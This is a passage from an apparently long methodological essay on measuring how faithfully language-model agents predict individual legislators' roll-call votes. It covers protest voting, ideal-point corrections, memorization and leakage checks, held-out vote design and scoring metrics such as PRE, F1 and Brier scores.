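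Other votes are tactical. A Senate leader whose side is about to lose may switch to the winning side because Senate rules allow a member of that side to ask for the vote to be reconsidered, so the switch isn't evidence of the leader's opinion of the bill. Members also use votes to send a message. In January 2023, a group of conservative Republicans repeatedly refused to back Kevin McCarthy for Speaker of the House, although they presumably didn't prefer the Democrat, Hakeem Jeffries. Fowler and Lewis (2026), in *Accounting for Protest Voting in the U.S. Congress*, show that if an analyst codes the 15 ballots as votes for or against McCarthy, a standard model makes these rebels look more liberal than they are.

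### When both ends oppose the same bill

About a month into the 2019–2021 Congress, the House voted on a bill to prevent another partial government shutdown. *Ends Against the Middle* (Duck-Mayr and Montgomery 2023) recounts that Republicans opposed it because it didn't fund a border wall, while some of the most liberal Democrats opposed it because it didn't cut funding for border detention enough. Standard ideal-point models can't represent opposition from both ends because they assume that the probability of a yea only rises, or only falls, from one end of the scale to the other. In these models, a nay shared with conservatives therefore counts as evidence of conservatism.

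A few votes against bills a member finds too timid can move her estimated position a long way. Suppose a Democrat, Rosa Vance, has a real position of −2, in a party whose moderates are around −0.5. The House votes on 100 liberal bills, each with β = −6 and a cut-point of 0. At −2, the formula gives Vance a yea probability of 0.999994 on every bill. She votes yea on 95 and nay on the other 5, which she thinks are too timid.

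At Vance's real position of −2, each of those nays has a probability of about 6 in a million. If the bill parameters are fixed, the best-fitting position is where the formula predicts 95 percent yeas. The logistic curve reaches 0.95 at 2.94, so −6x = 2.94 and x = −0.49. Her whole record is more than 10^17 times as probable there as at −2. A moderate Democrat who opposed five of the bills for being too liberal would get the same score. Votes on bills that divide the Democrats would move Vance's estimated position back to the left, but her party's leaders have little reason to schedule them.

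This happened to Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, Ilhan Omar, Ayanna Pressley and Rashida Tlaib, four Democrats known for being on the far left of their party. Lewis's *Why are Ocasio-Cortez, Omar, Pressley, and Tlaib estimated to be moderates* lists 13 votes that pulled them toward the centre. On an emergency spending bill in 2019, they were the only Democrats to vote nay, joining all but three Republicans. NOMINATE put Ocasio-Cortez at −0.330 and Tlaib at −0.290, while Lauren Underwood, another new Democrat, was at −0.594.

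Duck-Mayr and Montgomery solve this by giving each bill a point on the scale where support peaks, with the probability of a yea falling on both sides. This requires only one extra parameter per bill. When the peak lies far out at one end, the curve is almost the same as the usual one. They estimated that nearly 17 percent of the roll calls in the 2019–2021 House had opposition from both ends, and their model placed the four Democrats furthest to the left.

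Fowler and Lewis keep the usual curve but add a probability of protest, ρ, for each member of the majority party. It applies only when at least 90 percent of the party votes yea:

P(yea) = (1 − ρ) × F(βx − α)

If Vance's party is in the majority and united on all 100 bills, a ρ of 0.05 gives her a yea probability of 0.95 at her real position of −2. The 100 votes therefore fit a far-left protester and a sincere moderate equally well, and only her votes on other bills can distinguish the two. Jared Golden of Maine, for example, was the only Democrat to oppose a bill expanding background checks for gun purchases. The rest of his record is moderate, so Fowler and Lewis's model treats this vote as sincere. The standard model ranked the six members of the "Squad", the progressive group that includes Ocasio-Cortez, between 56th and 187th most liberal in the 2021–2023 House. Fowler and Lewis's model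 placed all six among the seven most liberal. Yet fewer than 1 in 500 votes since 1887 were protests by the model's definition. *Where is the Squad?* (2025) proposes another correction, which detects suspected protest votes and masks them during estimation.

The corrected scores put the Squad on the far left, but this is weak evidence for the corrections because the Squad's odd scores prompted much of this work. Fowler and Lewis used a better check, comparing scores with positions estimated from campaign donations. In 20 of 21 Congresses, their adjusted scores for the majority party correlated more strongly with those positions than standard scores did. They also found that standard scores are probably more reliable for the minority party, whose members have few chances to protest. A tester could therefore prefer legislators from years when their party was in the minority. Counting dissenting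 votes isn't enough to choose good subjects, because legislators dissent for different reasons. Duck-Mayr and Montgomery describe Thomas Massie as an extreme conservative who opposes his party's bills when they aren't conservative enough, so his dissents mean something different from a centrist Republican's.

### One score, different opinions

Even a sincere voting record loses information when an analyst reduces it to one number. Suppose a libertarian and a populist answer ten yes-or-no questions, five on the economy and five on social issues. The libertarian gives the conservative answer to every economic question and the liberal answer to every social one, and the populist does the reverse. If the questions count equally, both score in the middle of the scale, although they disagree on all ten.

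David Broockman, a political scientist at Berkeley, argued in 2016 that a citizen's ideological score measures how consistently they take one side more than how extreme their views are. Someone who wants to abolish both income tax and border controls may score in the middle, while someone who leans slightly left on every question scores at the liberal end.

Anthony Fowler, Jeffrey Lewis and four colleagues disagreed, arguing in 2023 that most people with middling scores really do hold centrist views. They sorted survey respondents by whether the spatial formula, a separate pattern of genuine opinions or random clicking best explained their answers. The formula best explained the answers of about three-quarters of respondents. They inferred that people in this group with middling scores were also in the middle on individual issues.

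In *Moderates*, Broockman and Lauderdale (2025) object that the comparison was unfair. The method allows for people anywhere along the scale, but it assumes that everyone whose genuine opinions don't fit the scale shares a single pattern of answers. If that pattern describes libertarians, the method has to classify populists as moderates. When Broockman and Lauderdale simulated 2,500 voters whose opinions varied on two sets of issues, the method recognised one group with mixed views but labelled the opposite group as fitting the scale.

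The simulation shows that the method can't establish that middling voters are centrists, but it doesn't show how many real voters hold mixed views. Yes-or-no questions are a poor way to measure this, because centrists, like voters with mixed views, have to pick a side on each one. Offering respondents an explicitly centrist policy would help, and Broockman and Lauderdale cite earlier research in which voters rarely chose one.

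The problem is less severe for recent members of Congress because one dimension accounts for nearly all of their votes, though that may be partly due to party pressure and control of the agenda. It could be serious for an ordinary citizen, since a proxy with exactly the libertarian's score could vote as the populist would, and so against the libertarian on all ten questions.

### Votes, donations and campaign platforms

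Researchers can also estimate positions from donations, by placing candidates close together if they share donors, or from the words in candidates' campaign platforms. Like votes, both separate Democrats from Republicans well. Within a party, however, the three sources often rank candidates differently from most to least liberal. Meisels, Huang and Tang (2026), in *Estimating Consensus Ideal Points Using Multi-Source Data*, compared them for House candidates from 2016 to 2024. Among Democrats, the correlation between positions from votes and positions from donations was 0.017, and the correlation between positions from donations and positions from platforms was slightly negative.

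Measuring ideology from donations instead of votes can reverse a finding about whether moderate Democrats attract more donors. In the same 516 observations, Meisels and colleagues found that Democrats with more conservative voting scores had more donors, while those with more conservative donation scores had fewer.

They propose a consensus score as a remedy. For each source, they calculate the distance between every pair of candidates, then find one set of positions that reproduces all these distances as closely as possible. The sources don't need to share a scale, and a candidate can be missing from one of them, so they could include challengers who had never voted in Congress. The data contain 5,389 observations, each covering one candidate in one election year. The consensus score agrees with each source better than the sources agree with one another, but among Democrats its correlation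 with donation scores is still only about 0.2.

Combining sources reduces the influence of problems that affect only one of them. For example, control of the agenda limits what members can vote on, but candidates can write about any issue in a platform. The combined result may still be no closer to a candidate's convictions, because a candidate may take the same strategic position in platforms and votes. Meisels and colleagues leave open whether the common element is sincere belief, strategy or partisanship. If a simulated legislator matches the votes but not the consensus score, the tester needs to explain the discrepancy and can't assume that the simulation is at fault.

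### Telling missed values from missed votes

Suppose one agent thinks Rosa Vance is a moderate and correctly predicts her five nays because it expects her to find the bills too liberal. Another agent knows she wants bolder bills but wrongly predicts five yeas because it assumes she will accept a small improvement. The first agent scores higher even though it understands her less well than the second does.

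A tester can expose the difference by asking both agents about a more liberal version of one of the bills. The agent that models Vance as a moderate should assign a lower probability to a yea, and the other agent a higher one. Vance never voted on that version, but her public explanation of her nay may show which agent is right. Real members often explain their votes. When the House voted on spending for 2020, Republicans complained that the bill cut the military, while Tlaib objected that it gave the "military industrial complex another $733B windfall". Politicians write these statements for an audience, so they aren't a direct record of belief. They also can't be an independent check if the tester has put them in the agent's prompt.

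Issue scales give a member a separate position for each policy area, so they would reveal an agent that had confused a libertarian with a populist. But each scale is based on fewer votes, so its positions are less certain. A tester can also compare opinions one law at a time, without scales. Matsusaka (2025) does this by comparing state legislators' votes on a law with their constituents' votes in a referendum on the same law. This can show that a legislator agrees with constituents on one issue and disagrees on another, which a comparison of overall scores could hide.

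Free votes, in which parties let members decide for themselves, help separate a member's values from party pressure. Britain's House of Commons holds them on matters of conscience such as assisted dying. Congress has no formal equivalent, but a tester could compare an agent's accuracy on moral issues, where Snyder and Groseclose found little party influence, with its accuracy on budgets and procedural motions, where they found a lot. An agent that does well on moral issues but predicts too many dissents on budgets probably understands the member but underestimates the influence of party leaders. If it does well only on budgets and procedure, it may have learned little beyond the party line.

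The list of issues with little party pressure needs updating before anyone relies on it, because Snyder and Groseclose's evidence is from the last century. They found no party influence on gun control, yet Golden was the only Democrat to oppose the background-check bill, and we can't tell from the vote alone whether the other Democrats agreed with the bill or felt obliged to support it. Finding real free votes is worth the effort if the aim is to build proxies for citizens, because free votes are the part of a legislator's record most like a citizen's ballot.

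## What the model is told, and what it already knows

To get a model to predict how Ellen Marsh will vote, a tester can give it her name, a list of her attributes, things she has said or some of her past votes, or can fine-tune it on her record. The model may also have learned about Marsh in training, or even memorized the vote it is supposed to predict. A test of fidelity therefore has to establish how much of the model's success comes from the information the tester supplied.

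### A name alone

A famous politician's name can be enough for a model to judge their political position. In *Large Language Models Can Be Used to Estimate the Latent Positions*, Wu, Nagler and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT-3.5, now long outdated, only the names, parties and states of two U.S. senators and asked which was more liberal. If both were Republicans, they asked which was more conservative, because ChatGPT tended to reply that neither was liberal. They ran each of the 5,151 possible pairs of the 102 senators from the 2019–2021 Congress three times.

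They turned the answers into a scale with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each senator a score, s, and treats each comparison as a contest:

P(ChatGPT calls senator i more conservative than senator j) = F(sᵢ − sⱼ)

F can be the same logistic curve as in the roll-call formula. If one senator scores 1 point above another, ChatGPT should call that senator more conservative 73 percent of the time, and if the gap is 3 points, 95 percent of the time. The estimated scores are the ones that make ChatGPT's actual answers most probable.

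These scores correlated with DW-NOMINATE at 0.967 across the whole Senate, but at 0.838 among Democrats and 0.649 among Republicans, so much of the overall agreement comes from ChatGPT telling the parties apart. Where the two measures disagree, ChatGPT's placement is sometimes better. It put Bernie Sanders at the liberal end, as political activists did in a survey, while DW-NOMINATE puts him and the Squad closer to the centre. Other disagreements look like the effect of reputation. DW-NOMINATE ranked Mitch McConnell the 38th most conservative senator and Chuck Grassley the 48th, while ChatGPT ranked them 2nd and 8th. Wu and colleagues think these gaps reflect senators' public stances on Donald Trump and his nominees. After they controlled for the other measures, ChatGPT's scores were more closely related to the activists' ratings (a partial correlation of 0.621) than to DW-NOMINATE (0.441).

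Wu and colleagues also built scales for single issues, on which Congress often holds too few votes to estimate positions. They asked ChatGPT which senator in each pair was more likely to support gun control and, in a separate run, which was more pro-choice. On guns, Sanders, whose state has a strong hunting tradition, moved to the middle of the Democrats. Pat Toomey, who had backed background checks, ranked as the Republican most in favour of gun control. On abortion, Susan Collins and Lisa Murkowski ranked among the Democrats.

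Among Republican senators, the gun scale explained 21 percent of the variation in National Rifle Association grades, while DW-NOMINATE explained almost none. But ChatGPT could have read those grades in training. A 2022 gun law provided a better check. The Senate voted on it nine months after ChatGPT's training data ended, so ChatGPT couldn't have been recalling the result. The gun scale helped predict which 15 Republicans would support the law, even after controlling for DW-NOMINATE, but the test covered only one bill.

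This kind of memory is useful for scaling senators, but it gets in the way of a fidelity test, because a model that can already place Sanders may do just as well without his record as with it. It also drops off quickly for less famous politicians. Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier (2025), in *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament*, found that Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, named the right political group for only 150 of 653 members when given only their names.

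### Attributes and statements

The obvious remedy is to give the model a list of the member's attributes, such as age, birthplace and party. In the European Parliament, most of the improvement came from party. Given only the name, the model scored 0.681 on a measure where 1 is perfect, barely above the 0.666 for always giving the most common answer. Adding the national party raised the score to 0.722, and adding every other attribute raised it only to 0.728. With such a list, the model would portray Marsh as a typical Republican from her district, and nothing in the list would explain her dissents.

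Yuan, Salamanca and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-Augmented LLMs for Swiss MP Ideology Prediction*, tested whether retrieving information about individual politicians helps a model place them ideologically. They asked GPT-5 to place 225 members of the Swiss lower house on a scale from 0 (right) to 10 (left) and compared its answers with ideal points estimated from 1,000 votes. Given only a member's name, party and party bloc, GPT-5 was off by 0.75 points on average. Adding the member's committees and other affiliations, retrieved from parliamentary records, reduced the error only to 0.72. Showing GPT-5 the scores of three other members as examples reduced it to 0.61, and using both reduced it to 0.58.

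Giving every member the average score of their party produced an error of only 0.30. This comparison favors the averages, since they come from the same scores GPT-5 had to guess. But the averages also ranked the members slightly better, with a correlation of 0.97 against GPT-5's 0.94. The retrieved material may have contained too little about individual members. In the examples Yuan and colleagues print, the summaries give a member's birthplace, canton and committees, then describe what the party stands for.

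*Toward a digital twin of U.S. Congress* (Helm, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead used members' own words, from a collection of more than 3 million tweets. For each of 13 bills, ChatGPT wrote 20 questions, such as whether the bill gave enough support to public health. For each question, a search program found the member's most similar tweet to it from before the vote. Llama 3 8B then received the member's name and that tweet, and wrote a new tweet answering the question. Helm and colleagues repeated this 20 times per question, turned the answers into embeddings, and measured how far apart the members' answers were. They predicted each member's vote from the votes of the members with the closest answers.

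The median accuracy across the bills was 87 percent, but on some bills the method did worse than assuming everyone would follow their party. It also needs the votes of many of the member's colleagues on the same bill, so it can't forecast a vote before anyone has cast one. Helm and colleagues found that it could be useful after one chamber had voted and before the other had. On four bills, senators whose generated tweets resembled those of a House dissenter from their own party were more likely to dissent themselves.

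When Helm and colleagues skipped the generated tweets and compared the retrieved ones directly, median accuracy was only 62 percent. They conclude that Llama turned tweets with little information about the vote into much more informative ones. Llama may have picked up opinions in the old tweets that the embeddings did not capture, or it may have recognised the member's name and written what a Democrat or a Republican would say. The second explanation would mean that the predictions depended on memory, and hiding the names could have tested it. Helm and colleagues first wrote that their system reasonably satisfied the definition of a digital twin, but in the published version they say only that it "moves towards satisfying" it.

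In Gudiño-Rosero's study, agents representing Swiss lawmakers look up speeches, votes and other documents in a knowledge graph, a database that stores how people, proposals and statements are connected. But the study aims to test whether the statements these agents produce for their party through deliberation cover more of the party's internal disagreements than its official communications do.

Fine-tuning, which Gudiño-Rosero used with Brazilians' choices between policy proposals, can take in a much longer record than a prompt can. But a tester has to train the model again to remove or replace part of that record, whereas editing a prompt takes seconds.

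| Study | Information about each person | The person's own votes? |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, 2023 | Name, party and state | No |
| Kreutner and colleagues, 2025 | Name and attributes, or a summary of a Wikipedia page | No |
| Helm and colleagues, 2025 | Name and earlier tweets | No, but colleagues' votes on the same bill |
| Li, Gong and Jiang, in *Political Actor Agent*, 2025 | Profile and a sample of votes | Yes, 20 votes |
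| Yuan and colleagues, 2026 | Name and party, with committees, speeches or sponsored proposals | No |
| Gudiño-Rosero, 2026 (Swiss agents) | Speeches, votes and other documents | Yes, among other records |

Most of these studies did not show the model a legislator's voting record, though it is the most direct evidence of how someone votes. Only Li and colleagues gave a model some of a legislator's votes and had it predict the others.

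### Twenty votes in the prompt

Embedding models like the one Kraft and colleagues built need a lot of training data and give no readable reasons for their predictions. As an alternative, Li and colleagues at Wuhan University built the Political ActorAgent, which uses a language model to play every member of a legislature. They tested it with GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, on 432 members of the House of Representatives and on votes from the 117th and 118th Congresses, which sat from 2021 to 2025.

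To simulate Marsh, the system would build a profile that draws on her Wikipedia page and add 20 votes sampled from her record. The agent playing Marsh would then consider each bill from three points of view before voting yea or nay. Agents playing leaders would vote first, so the others could take those votes into account.

This last step imitates the influence of party leaders that Fowler found in real votes. It probably makes the predictions more accurate, but it also lets the agent get Marsh's vote right by following a simulated leader, without understanding her. The agent's written reasons can't establish whether it followed the leader or understood Marsh. Li and colleagues count these reasons as an advantage because people can read them, but Kreutner and colleagues warn that a model's stated reasoning may badly misrepresent what produced its answer.

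The full system predicted between 91 and 92 percent of votes correctly. Accuracy fell to 83.4 percent without the voting records, roughly doubling the number of errors, and to 78.6 percent without any profile. The system may have reached 78.6 percent without using any knowledge of the members, since always guessing yea was right about 85 percent of the time in the older votes that Gerrish and Blei used.

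The 20 votes therefore added more than the rest of the profile did. *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) found a similar pattern when a model predicted how optimistic each chief financial officer in a survey would be about the economy. Predictions based only on the executive's own earlier answers explained 31 percent of the variation in responses, while those based on a profile of the firm, material retrieved from the web, or both explained about 10 percent.

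It is less clear that the model learned about individuals from the 20 votes. The votes also show how a member's party votes on various kinds of bills, which a small model may not know well. If Marsh dissents on 10 percent of votes, a random sample of 20 contains two dissents on average and has a 12 percent chance of containing none. For a member who dissents on 3 percent, the chance of seeing no dissent is 54 percent. A sample with no dissents looks exactly like a loyal party member's record. Li and colleagues don't report a party-line baseline, which would have shown how the model's predictions compared with assuming that members always vote with their party.

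### Do longer records still make predictions worse?

A sample of 100 of Marsh's votes would almost certainly include several dissents, but Li and colleagues found that longer records made the predictions worse. Their model, GPT-4o-mini, may have been poor at picking out the few relevant votes among many irrelevant ones, and a newer model might do better.

The closest recent tests use other kinds of personal history, and their results are mixed. In *CFOs Meet LLMs*, the predictions explained 33 percent of the variation when the model had one to three of an executive's earlier answers, and 49 percent when it had more than three. Executives with long histories may be easier to predict for other reasons, but there is no sign here that extra answers make predictions worse. *PersonaFactor* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B, a small open model, improved quickly with the first few items from a user's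 history, then levelled off with slight dips.

Larger models don't always make good use of a history either. In *APeB* (2026), GPT-5.2 picked out the item a user had chosen 23.8 percent of the time without any history and 24.7 percent of the time with six relevant records. Simply adding more context brought little further benefit. When Yuan and colleagues raised the limit on retrieved items from 10 to 100, the error rose from 0.75 to 0.79 with members' affiliations but fell from 0.85 to 0.80 with their sponsored proposals.

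*LUCid* (2026) shows that irrelevant material in the prompt can make models much less accurate. Its questions depend on facts about a user that are hidden in earlier conversations. Models answered 74.4 percent of the questions correctly when the prompt included only the relevant conversations. Adding a few unrelated ones lowered this to 60.3 percent, and a much longer history lowered it to 47.5 percent, hardly better than the 46.1 percent they scored with no history.

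A trained filter can prevent some of this damage. In *Beyond Retrieval* (2026), a component that had learned how much weight to give each record did better with a user's full history than with only the 10 to 50 records that best matched the question. So the effect that Li and colleagues found still appears in newer models, but it depends on how much of the record is irrelevant and on whether anything helps the model ignore the irrelevant part.

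None of these newer tests used roll-call votes. A tester could settle this for Marsh by having the model make the same predictions from 20, 100 and all 800 of the votes it is allowed to see.

### Remembering the answers

GPT-4o-mini's training data run to October 2023, so they cover the whole 117th Congress and the first nine months of the 118th. The data could have included information about many of the votes the model was predicting. To check for this, Li and colleagues removed the members' names in one test, where accuracy was 90.8 percent, and replaced them with other people's names in another, where it was 90.1 percent.

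These results are reassuring because the agents mostly followed the profile they received, whatever name was on it. If the model had been recalling each member's votes, the wrong name should have led it to the wrong person's votes, and accuracy would have fallen much further.

A profile can identify someone even without a name, because few members of the House share a birthplace, a district and an earlier career. Yeste, Greco and colleagues (2026), in *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?*, had the same problem with posts by the leaders of Spain's three main parties. They replaced names, parties and hashtags with placeholders, but a post written on behalf of the government could only have come from the prime minister, Pedro Sánchez.

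The profiles may also have contained some of the answers. Li and colleagues collected the Wikipedia pages in March 2024, after many of the votes had taken place. Pages about members of Congress often mention how they voted on major bills, and hiding the name at the top doesn't remove that information.

The text of a bill can also leak the answer. A model that recognises the American Rescue Plan, the 2021 pandemic relief law, may have learned in training that no Republican in Congress voted for it. It could then predict Marsh's nay from the party in her profile alone. Hiding or swapping her name would not prevent this.

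*Commit or Abstain?* (2026) tests for such knowledge directly in the legal domain. Models read a passage from a court opinion and chose which of five statements gave the ruling of a case cited in the passage, so guessing would score 20 percent. Replacing the case names and citations with invented ones barely lowered accuracy, which fell from 90.1 to 89.4 percent for a model called pplx-decider. When given only the citation, without the passage, pplx-decider still chose correctly 71.2 percent of the time, and Gemini 3.8 Flash 74.4 percent. The models knew many of the cases but didn't need that knowledge when they had the passage.

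The same check would be easy to run on votes in Congress. The tester would give the model only a bill's number and title and Marsh's party, then ask how she voted. If the model does nearly as well as it did with the full profile, the original score is weak evidence that it can represent her.

### Keeping memory out of the test

Marsh's held-out votes all date from after the training cutoff, so the model can't have memorized them. *Who Gets Counted?* (2026) shows how to check whether the date matters. Its models guess the race of North Carolina voters from their names, and they could have seen the answers because the state publishes its voter file. The study compared voters who registered before and after each model's cutoff, leaving out the month after it as a buffer. Claude Haiku was right about 82.6 percent of the earlier voters and 81.5 percent of the 675 later ones, so it was probably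 not recalling answers from the file. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) reports the same pattern, and accuracy also held up on invented names that appear in no voter file.

Votes in Congress need more care because the agenda changes over time. If accuracy falls after the cutoff, the model may no longer be able to rely on memorized votes, or the later bills may have split the parties in less predictable ways. The tester can compare the model with the party-line baseline in both periods to see whether the votes became harder to predict. This comparison should cover many members and many bills, because one member's record is too short. With 200 votes and an accuracy of 90 percent, the standard error is about 2 percentage points.

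Everything else in the prompt, including the Wikipedia page, also has to come from before the vote. The tester should also leave out votes that nearly give away the answer, such as Marsh's vote a week earlier on an amendment to the same bill. *Necessary for What?* (2026) takes a similar precaution with survey respondents, giving the model eight of a person's earlier answers, chosen by a fixed rule that ignores their content. In one of its two surveys, the rule also skips questions closely related to the one whose answer the model has to predict.

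Using recent votes doesn't stop a model from relying on what it knows about the person or the party. *Predicting the Court* (Stillwell and Harrington, 2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 on every case argued in the Supreme Court term that began in October 2025. The models predicted individual justices' votes fairly well, but much of this accuracy reflected the usual division between liberal and conservative justices. They also predicted too many ideological splits, especially in politically charged cases that the court decided on narrow technical grounds. A model's knowledge of a politician can also be out of date. Yeste and colleagues found that, in every poll up to the model's June 2024 cutoff, simulated Spanish voters ranked the party leaders as real voters did. From 2025, the match weakened among voters on the right.

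Masking the names is therefore still necessary with new votes, and the tester has to check that it worked. Before their experiment, Yeste and colleagues asked their model, gpt-oss-20b, 20 times about each Spanish leader and each of three controls (two invented names and a meaningless code). It recognised the leaders every time and never recognised the controls. For Marsh, the tester could show the model her masked profile and ask who she is. If it often names her, the profile needs to be vaguer, perhaps giving the type of district instead of its number. A vaguer profile makes even an honest model somewhat less accurate, because the details that identify Marsh may also help to explain her votes.

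Swapping voting records between people shows whether a model has used what is distinctive about a person. *Less Is Personal* (2026) applies this idea to personal assistants by replacing a user's records with other people's records on the same subjects. If a record helps only because it is a good example of the task, the replacement would work equally well. In *APeB*, models did better with a user's own history than with a shuffled or altered one, which suggests that the content matters.

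In Marsh's case, the tester would replace her 20 sampled votes with another Republican's votes on the same 20 bills and change nothing else. Suppose the model predicts 186 of the 200 held-out votes correctly with her own record. If it still gets 186 with her colleague's, it has learned nothing from her record beyond how Republicans vote. If it gets 181, the votes that set her apart account for five correct predictions, and most of the five should be among her 20 dissents. The replacement must come from her own party, because a Democrat's record would probably change many predictions but show only that the model can recognise a Democrat.

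Finally, a tester can invent a legislator, whose votes no model could have memorized. One way is to choose an ideal point, say 0.8, and draw votes at random from the spatial formula, using the β and α estimated for real bills. The tester then gives the model some of these votes and has it predict the rest. Unlike with a real member, the tester knows the highest accuracy to expect. On the two conservative bills worked out earlier, a member at 0.8 votes yea with probability 0.65 and 0.86, so the best guess, yea, is right 65 percent of the time on the first and 86 percent on the second. If half the bills are of each kind, the highest expected accuracy is about 75 percent, and a much higher score would mean that the answers had leaked.

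The invented record can also contradict the party stereotype. For example, a record of a Republican voting for low taxes and for every gun-control bill would test whether the model follows the votes or relies on the party label. Because an invented legislator faces no pressure from party leaders and makes no deals, this can show that the model reads a voting record correctly, but real votes are needed to show that it represents a real person faithfully.

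## Scoring predictions on held-out votes

An agent that correctly predicts 186 of Ellen Marsh's 200 held-out votes may have learned a lot about her or almost nothing, depending on which votes the tester held out and how well a much simpler method would have predicted them.

### Which votes to hide

The voting record can be treated as a table with a row for each legislator and a column for each bill. A tester can hide scattered cells, whole columns, or every column after a certain date.

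Hidden votes are easiest to predict when they are scattered through the record. Suppose the tester hides Marsh's vote on a farm bill but leaves her colleagues' votes on it visible. The spatial formula can then predict her vote from theirs without using the bill's text. *The Issue-Adjusted Ideal Point Model* (Gerrish and Blei, 2012) used this design to test a model that lets a lawmaker's position shift from issue to issue. The model gave the hidden votes a higher probability than an ordinary ideal-point model did, but Kraft and colleagues point out that it can't predict votes on a new bill. Predicting scattered votes is a good check on a scaling method, but it doesn't test whether the method can forecast votes on new bills.

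When every vote on a bill is hidden, the model can't use some legislators' votes on it to predict the others, so it has to work out from the text who will support the bill. Training on other bills from the same Congress still helps, as it did in Gerrish and Blei's tests, and *Party Matters* measured how much. One of its models read only bill summaries and was trained on votes from 2005 to 2012. It predicted 81.1 percent of votes correctly on hidden bills from those years, 77.6 percent on bills from 2013 and 2014, and 69.8 percent on bills from 2015 and 2016, where always guessing yea would have scored 61.1 percent.

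*Party Matters* explains the drop in accuracy by which party controls the agenda. About three-quarters of the bills that reach a vote have a sponsor from the party in power, so a model trained on one period can learn the usual slant of health bills, for example, without learning to detect it from the text. Its predictions then suffer when the slant changes. Adding the share of a bill's sponsors from each party raised accuracy to 82.7 percent for 2013 and 2014, but only to 71.9 percent for the next two years, when a conservative bloc called the Freedom Caucus split the House Republicans. People who rely on a proxy will always ask it about bills later than its training data, so holding out later votes is the test closest to real use.

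When a language model makes the predictions, the held-out votes must also come after its training cutoff. Telling the model to ignore later events is a weak substitute, since a tester can't verify that it did. *Large Language Models* (2024), a paper on using these models in economics, included such an instruction when asking GPT-4o whether 10,000 randomly chosen bills would pass Congress. It also had GPT-4o try to complete the bills' summaries, which can show whether the model already knows the text.

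Splitting by date can still leak answers, because the Senate usually takes two recorded votes on a nominee, one to end debate and one to confirm. If the first is in the prompt and the second is in the test, the agent can copy the answer. Both votes should go on the same side of the split. Even then, 100 such votes may contain only 50 separate decisions, and Roll Call warns that counting both votes on a nominee inflates its party unity figures. Nominations accounted for 338 of the 577 party unity votes that Senate Republicans won in 2025.

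### What accuracy leaves out

Accuracy, the share of predictions that are right, is easy to understand, but it can be misleadingly high because legislatures pass many bills that hardly anyone opposes. *Issue-Specific Polarization and Cohesion in a Multi-Party Legislature* (2026) reports that in South Korea's National Assembly between 2004 and 2008, the average bill that reached the floor won 96.1 percent of the votes. Members had settled most disputes in committee. A program that predicted "yea" every time would have been right on about 96 percent of the votes on those bills.

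The usual remedy is to drop the near-unanimous votes. The Korean study excluded bills with more than 97.5 percent or less than 2.5 percent support, as well as those without usable records, leaving 494 of 1,936. Even in its final sample, 88.3 percent of votes were yeas. *Party Matters* dropped the roughly 42 percent of bills that fewer than 1 percent of members opposed. On the remaining bills, always guessing yea was right about 68 percent of the time, compared with 84.5 percent in Kraft and colleagues' data. An accuracy of 85 percent would therefore beat that baseline by about 17 points in *Party Matters* but by only half a point in the Kraft data.

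Proportional reduction in error, or PRE, makes such scores easier to compare:

PRE = (baseline's errors − model's errors) / baseline's errors

A perfect model has a proportional reduction in error (PRE) of 1, a model no better than the baseline has a PRE of 0, and a worse one has a negative PRE. In the version that Carroll and colleagues use, the baseline predicts that everyone votes with the winning side, so its errors are the votes on the losing side. If a bill passes by 60 to 40 and a model gets 10 votes wrong, its accuracy is 90 percent and its PRE is 0.75. On a bill that passes by 95 to 5, a model with 4 errors has a higher accuracy, 96 percent, but a PRE of only 0.2.

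Aggregate PRE adds up the errors over many bills before dividing. For all Congresses up to 2014, Carroll and colleagues' scores, which had been fitted to the same votes, classified 87.2 percent of votes correctly, with an aggregate PRE of 0.62. This implies that always predicting the winning side would have classified about 66 percent correctly. The Korean study held out 19,556 scattered votes. A standard two-dimensional ideal-point model got 80.4 percent of them right, but its aggregate PRE was −0.83, meaning it made nearly twice as many errors as a rule that followed the majority on each bill. The study attributes this to the model's lack of a term for how readily each legislator votes yea. A rival model that had such a term, and also measured distances between members and bills, got 93.2 percent right, with an aggregate PRE of 0.36.

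F1 looks at one kind of answer at a time. For nays, precision is the share of predicted nays that really were nays, and recall is the share of real nays that the model found. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A single reported F1 is usually an average of the F1 values for each answer, and it depends on how those values are weighted. Kreutner and colleagues weighted each answer by how common it was. In their 47 votes from the European Parliament, about 77 percent of the choices were for, 17 percent against and 6 percent abstentions. Always answering "for" gives an F1 of 0.87 on that answer and 0 on the other two. The plain average is 0.29, but the weighted average is about 0.67, so weighted F1 has much the same weakness as accuracy.

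The weighting can hide an improvement. When Kreutner and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from 2024, summaries of members' Wikipedia pages and asked it to reason before answering, the model correctly identified 199 abstentions instead of 19. Its F1 for votes against rose from 0.22 to 0.28, but its weighted F1 fell from 0.712 to 0.697 because it missed more of the votes in favour.

All of these measures treat a hesitant wrong answer the same as a confident one. Suppose Marsh votes nay on a bill after one agent gave her a 60 percent chance of voting yea and another gave her 99 percent. The Brier score is the squared difference between the predicted probability of a yea and the actual vote (1 for yea, 0 for nay), averaged over all votes. Lower is better, and on this vote the first agent scores 0.36 and the second 0.98. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability the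 agent gave to the actual vote, so higher is better. It penalizes confident errors more heavily, giving the first agent −0.92 and the second −4.61. Under either score, an agent does best on average by stating the probability its evidence supports.

### When 88 is better than 92

Daniel Reyes, another imaginary member, votes with his party on 92 of 100 held-out votes and dissents on the other 8. The party-line baseline gets 92 right. An agent given his record correctly predicts 84 of the 92 loyal votes and 4 of the 8 dissents, for a total of 88.

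| | Party-line baseline | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Votes predicted correctly | 92 of 100 | 88 of 100 |
| Loyal votes predicted | 92 of 92 | 84 of 92 |
| Dissents predicted | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| F1 for dissents | 0 | 0.40 |
| PRE, compared with the party line | 0 | −0.5 |

The agent predicted 12 dissents, of which 4 were real, so its precision is 0.33 and its recall is 0.5. Picking 12 votes at random would catch one real dissent on average, with less than a 1 percent chance of catching four or more. The agent's predictions therefore contain some information about when Reyes votes against his party, which the baseline's cannot.

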